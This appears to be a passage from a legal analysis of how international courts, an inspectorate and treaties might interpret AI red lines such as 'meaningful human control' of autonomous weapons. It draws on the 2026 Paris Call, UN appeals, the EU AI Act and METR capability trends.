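The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is a voluntary declaration signed on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which reproduces the full text, lists nine governments and nine companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating advanced models and better reporting of incidents, and the developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control. The declaration prohibits nothing and names no one to interpret it. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red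 Lines, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he asked the Security Council for urgent talks on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

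These are appeals, and governments have not yet agreed on a text, so there is no binding global AI red line and no court assigned to interpret one. A state that used AI to break an existing treaty could still face a case at the ICJ if that treaty gave the Court jurisdiction.

### Three readings of "meaningful human control"

Guterres told the Security Council that AI must not erode "human control over the use of force". Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually ask for *meaningful* human control, because someone who presses a button without knowing what the weapon will hit controls very little. Judges would have to decide much of what "meaningful" requires.

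Suppose governments agree never to use force through an AI system without meaningful human control. They make it a crime to order such an attack, and they create an inspectorate to approve systems before armies use them. An army deploys an approved system that selects targets and gives operators 20 seconds to veto each one. The operators veto almost nothing. The system then mistakes a bus for a military truck, nobody stops the strike, and 30 civilians die.

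The inspectorate, like any court that reviews its decisions, has to judge the product before anyone has misused it. It might borrow from the Council of Europe's explanatory report, which describes human oversight of AI decisions that affect people's rights. Under that description, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, and it should respond to its operator, who should have the necessary competence, training and authority. An inspector can test the veto and read the training manual, but cannot know how hurried the operators will be in a war. The inspectorate therefore has good reason to accept a working veto as meaningful control.

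A court judging the state would know how the army had used the system. If operators faced hundreds of targets a night and approved nearly all of them, the judges could find that no human had really decided anything. They would not have to identify a guilty person. They would also have a reason to reject the inspectorate's reading, which would let a government comply by installing a button that its soldiers never had time to use.

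A criminal court trying the army's commander for using force without meaningful human control should resolve any doubt about the crime's definition in the commander's favour, as the International Criminal Court's statute requires for the crimes it covers. The judges might well acquit, because an operator could have stopped the strike.

The prosecutors might instead charge the commander with an ordinary war crime, such as an indiscriminate attack, and the commander might blame the machine. Guterres warned against AI becoming "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". Judges who share his concern have a reason to find that people were in control, because otherwise nobody may answer for the deaths. On either charge, then, the criminal court may lean towards finding human control where the court judging the state finds none, and the state's lawyers would quote the criminal judgment.

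The ICTY's judges had a similar incentive in *Tadić* to adopt a looser test of control, which brought more victims under the rules on grave breaches. The table shows how the three bodies might rule if the facts were different.

| Facts | Inspectorate | Court judging the state | Court trying the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Control | Probably no control | Probably control |
| Operators have 20 minutes and reject a third of the targets | Control | Control | Control |
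| The commander orders operators to approve everything | Control, since the design is the same | No control | Probably no control, and the commander is guilty |
| The veto does not work, and nobody in the army knows | No control, if a test reveals the fault | No control | No control, but the commander may lack guilty knowledge |

The two courts are most likely to disagree when operators have a veto but rarely use it. That could be common, because one reason to buy such a system is to strike faster than people can deliberate.

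### Separate questions and separate orders

Courts could keep two tests of control because they came to use one for classifying wars and the other for holding states responsible. The same division isn't possible in the bus case, because all three bodies apply the same words to the same system. A state cannot plan its operations around a phrase that one body takes to mean a working button and another takes to mean real deliberation.

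The drafters could separate the questions in advance, as the EU did with its new ban on sexual images. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for making such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken adequate precautions. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so a user who makes an image by accident does not break it. A regulator can therefore penalise the company even when the user did nothing wrong, without contradiction. The preamble gives "effective control" another meaning, a company's continuing hold over a system that it runs through, for instance, a website.

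An AI weapons treaty could work the same way. Inspectors would check that the veto works, states would have to give operators enough time to use it, and commanders would be guilty if they knowingly denied operators that time. Unlike the two Hague courts, tribunals would then have separate questions from the start.

Conflicting orders would be harder to avoid with AI. The Hague courts judged different parties, but rulings on AI are more likely to concern the same product. If one body approves a system and another bans it, the company can comply with both by withdrawing it. A government may not be able to avoid the conflict as easily. Suppose a court orders it to ban a foreign company's system, and the company brings a claim under an investment treaty. Arbitrators who read the red line more loosely might order the government to compensate the company for a ban the court required.

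A lenient ruling in one country could also make strict rulings elsewhere ineffective. If a court allows a company to release a system that copies itself across the internet, copies may reach countries whose courts forbid its release.

### A shared text and a senior court

Judges who disagreed about militias at least had the ILC's articles in common. For AI, legal texts agree mostly on what the technology is. The Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act define an AI system in nearly the same words, which come from the OECD. They share no definition of prohibited uses, because the convention leaves bans to each party.

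Even the duties the convention contains may vary between parties, because each party declares how it will deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The Conference of the Parties could narrow these differences through its recommendations, but only once the convention is in force.

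Technical standards might help too. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives them an important role in filling gaps, and the Paris Call promises common ones. But the EU's standards for high-risk AI systems were late, which was one reason it postponed its rules on those systems by 12 or 16 months. The postponed rules include the AI Act's human oversight requirement, so judges will have little chance to interpret it soon.

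The ICJ's standing was probably the main reason its test prevailed for state responsibility. It could have the same effect for a red line if the treaty gave the ICJ jurisdiction or the General Assembly asked it for an advisory opinion. But the other courts deferred to the ICJ on general international law, its speciality, and might see less reason to defer on how long an operator needs to check a target.

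The EU's Court of Justice would be especially hard to align with other tribunals. Under Article 27 of the AI convention, EU members apply EU rules among themselves, and the Court is protective of its authority over those rules. In 2006 it held that Ireland had broken EU law by taking a dispute with the United Kingdom over a nuclear plant to an outside tribunal. If Article 5 of the AI Act and a global treaty contained the same red line, the Court could treat the ICJ's reading as informative and still apply its own in the EU's 27 member countries.

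### Seven years and seven months

The ICJ took eight years to answer the 1999 *Tadić* appeal judgment. The delay was tolerable partly because the kinds of facts in dispute changed little. Governments that backed militias in 2007 supplied money, weapons and advisers, as they had in 1999.

AI systems change much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of models' time horizons by METR, an independent evaluator. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon on largely software tasks was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

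At that rate the horizon would grow tenfold in a year. Over the gap between the two judgments, it would double about 25 times, growing by a factor of more than 30 million. The trend shouldn't be extended that far, but a court that responded to another after only two years would still be writing about systems very different from those in the first case.

For a slow court, the rate at which AI time horizons grow matters more than their exact level, and the rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

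Longer tasks also change what a phrase like "meaningful human control" requires. An expert can check an hour of an agent's work fairly closely before approving it. If the agent does the equivalent of several days' work before anyone looks, the same approval provides much less control. A reading that judges find sensible for one generation of systems might permit almost unsupervised action by the next.

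Legislators can sometimes move faster than courts. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and less than two years later the EU had amended Article 5 to deal with "nudification" apps. If the Court of Justice misread the article, the EU could correct the error by amending the article again. An international treaty may be much harder to change. An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

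### Where the comparison breaks down

A split over a red line should spread less easily than the split over attribution did. Attribution is a secondary rule that applies to nearly every obligation a state has, so the dispute over the control test used for the contras came up again in cases about a motorway and an airliner. A red line is a primary rule that governs specific conduct, so two courts could disagree about human control of weapons without creating any doubt about the rules on social scoring.

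The genocide cases give some reason to expect tribunals to agree on primary rules, but in those cases the ICJ and the ICTY shared both a definition and a task. Governments could give courts the same definition of a red line by copying its wording into the statute of any criminal court that applies it, but it would be harder to give the courts the same task.

Whether tribunals divide also depends on the red line. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission is like the definition of genocide because judges mainly have to establish whether something happened. A requirement of meaningful human control is different because control is a matter of degree, as it is between a state and a militia, and a court can set the required degree to suit its own purpose. The split over attribution is therefore a better guide to how courts would treat this requirement than their agreement on genocide,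 even though the requirement is a primary rule.

The older dispute over attribution could also return under the new AI convention, which applies to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". To decide whether a company was acting on a government's behalf, a court would need some test of the link between them, and lawyers would propose both effective control and overall control.

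Companies might make a split between courts matter less by following the strictest reading everywhere. Under Article 2 (in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the seller is based. If a company has to train a model differently to satisfy European judges, it may find it cheaper to sell that model everywhere than to train a second one, and a more lenient ruling in another court would then change very little. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this worldwide spread of EU rules through companies the "Brussels effect".

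Some evidence suggests that companies will not always apply the strictest reading worldwide. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the continued export of AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. A company can stop selling a banned product in Europe but keep selling it elsewhere, or switch off a feature only for European users. The strictest reading is most likely to spread when it affects how a company builds a model, and least likely when the company can comply by changing settings.

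Market pressure affects armies even less. Neither the AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention covers defence, and an army that builds a targeting system for its own use has no European customers to lose. Companies' caution might therefore reduce the effects of a disagreement over consumer products, but it would do little for the people on the bus.

The comparison also assumes that courts will have jurisdiction. The ICJ could rule on Srebrenica because a clause in the Genocide Convention allowed it to, but no AI treaty now has a similar clause. Unless governments agree to one, each will decide for itself whether its weapons are under meaningful human control, and two armies with the same system could give opposite answers without having to defend them in court.
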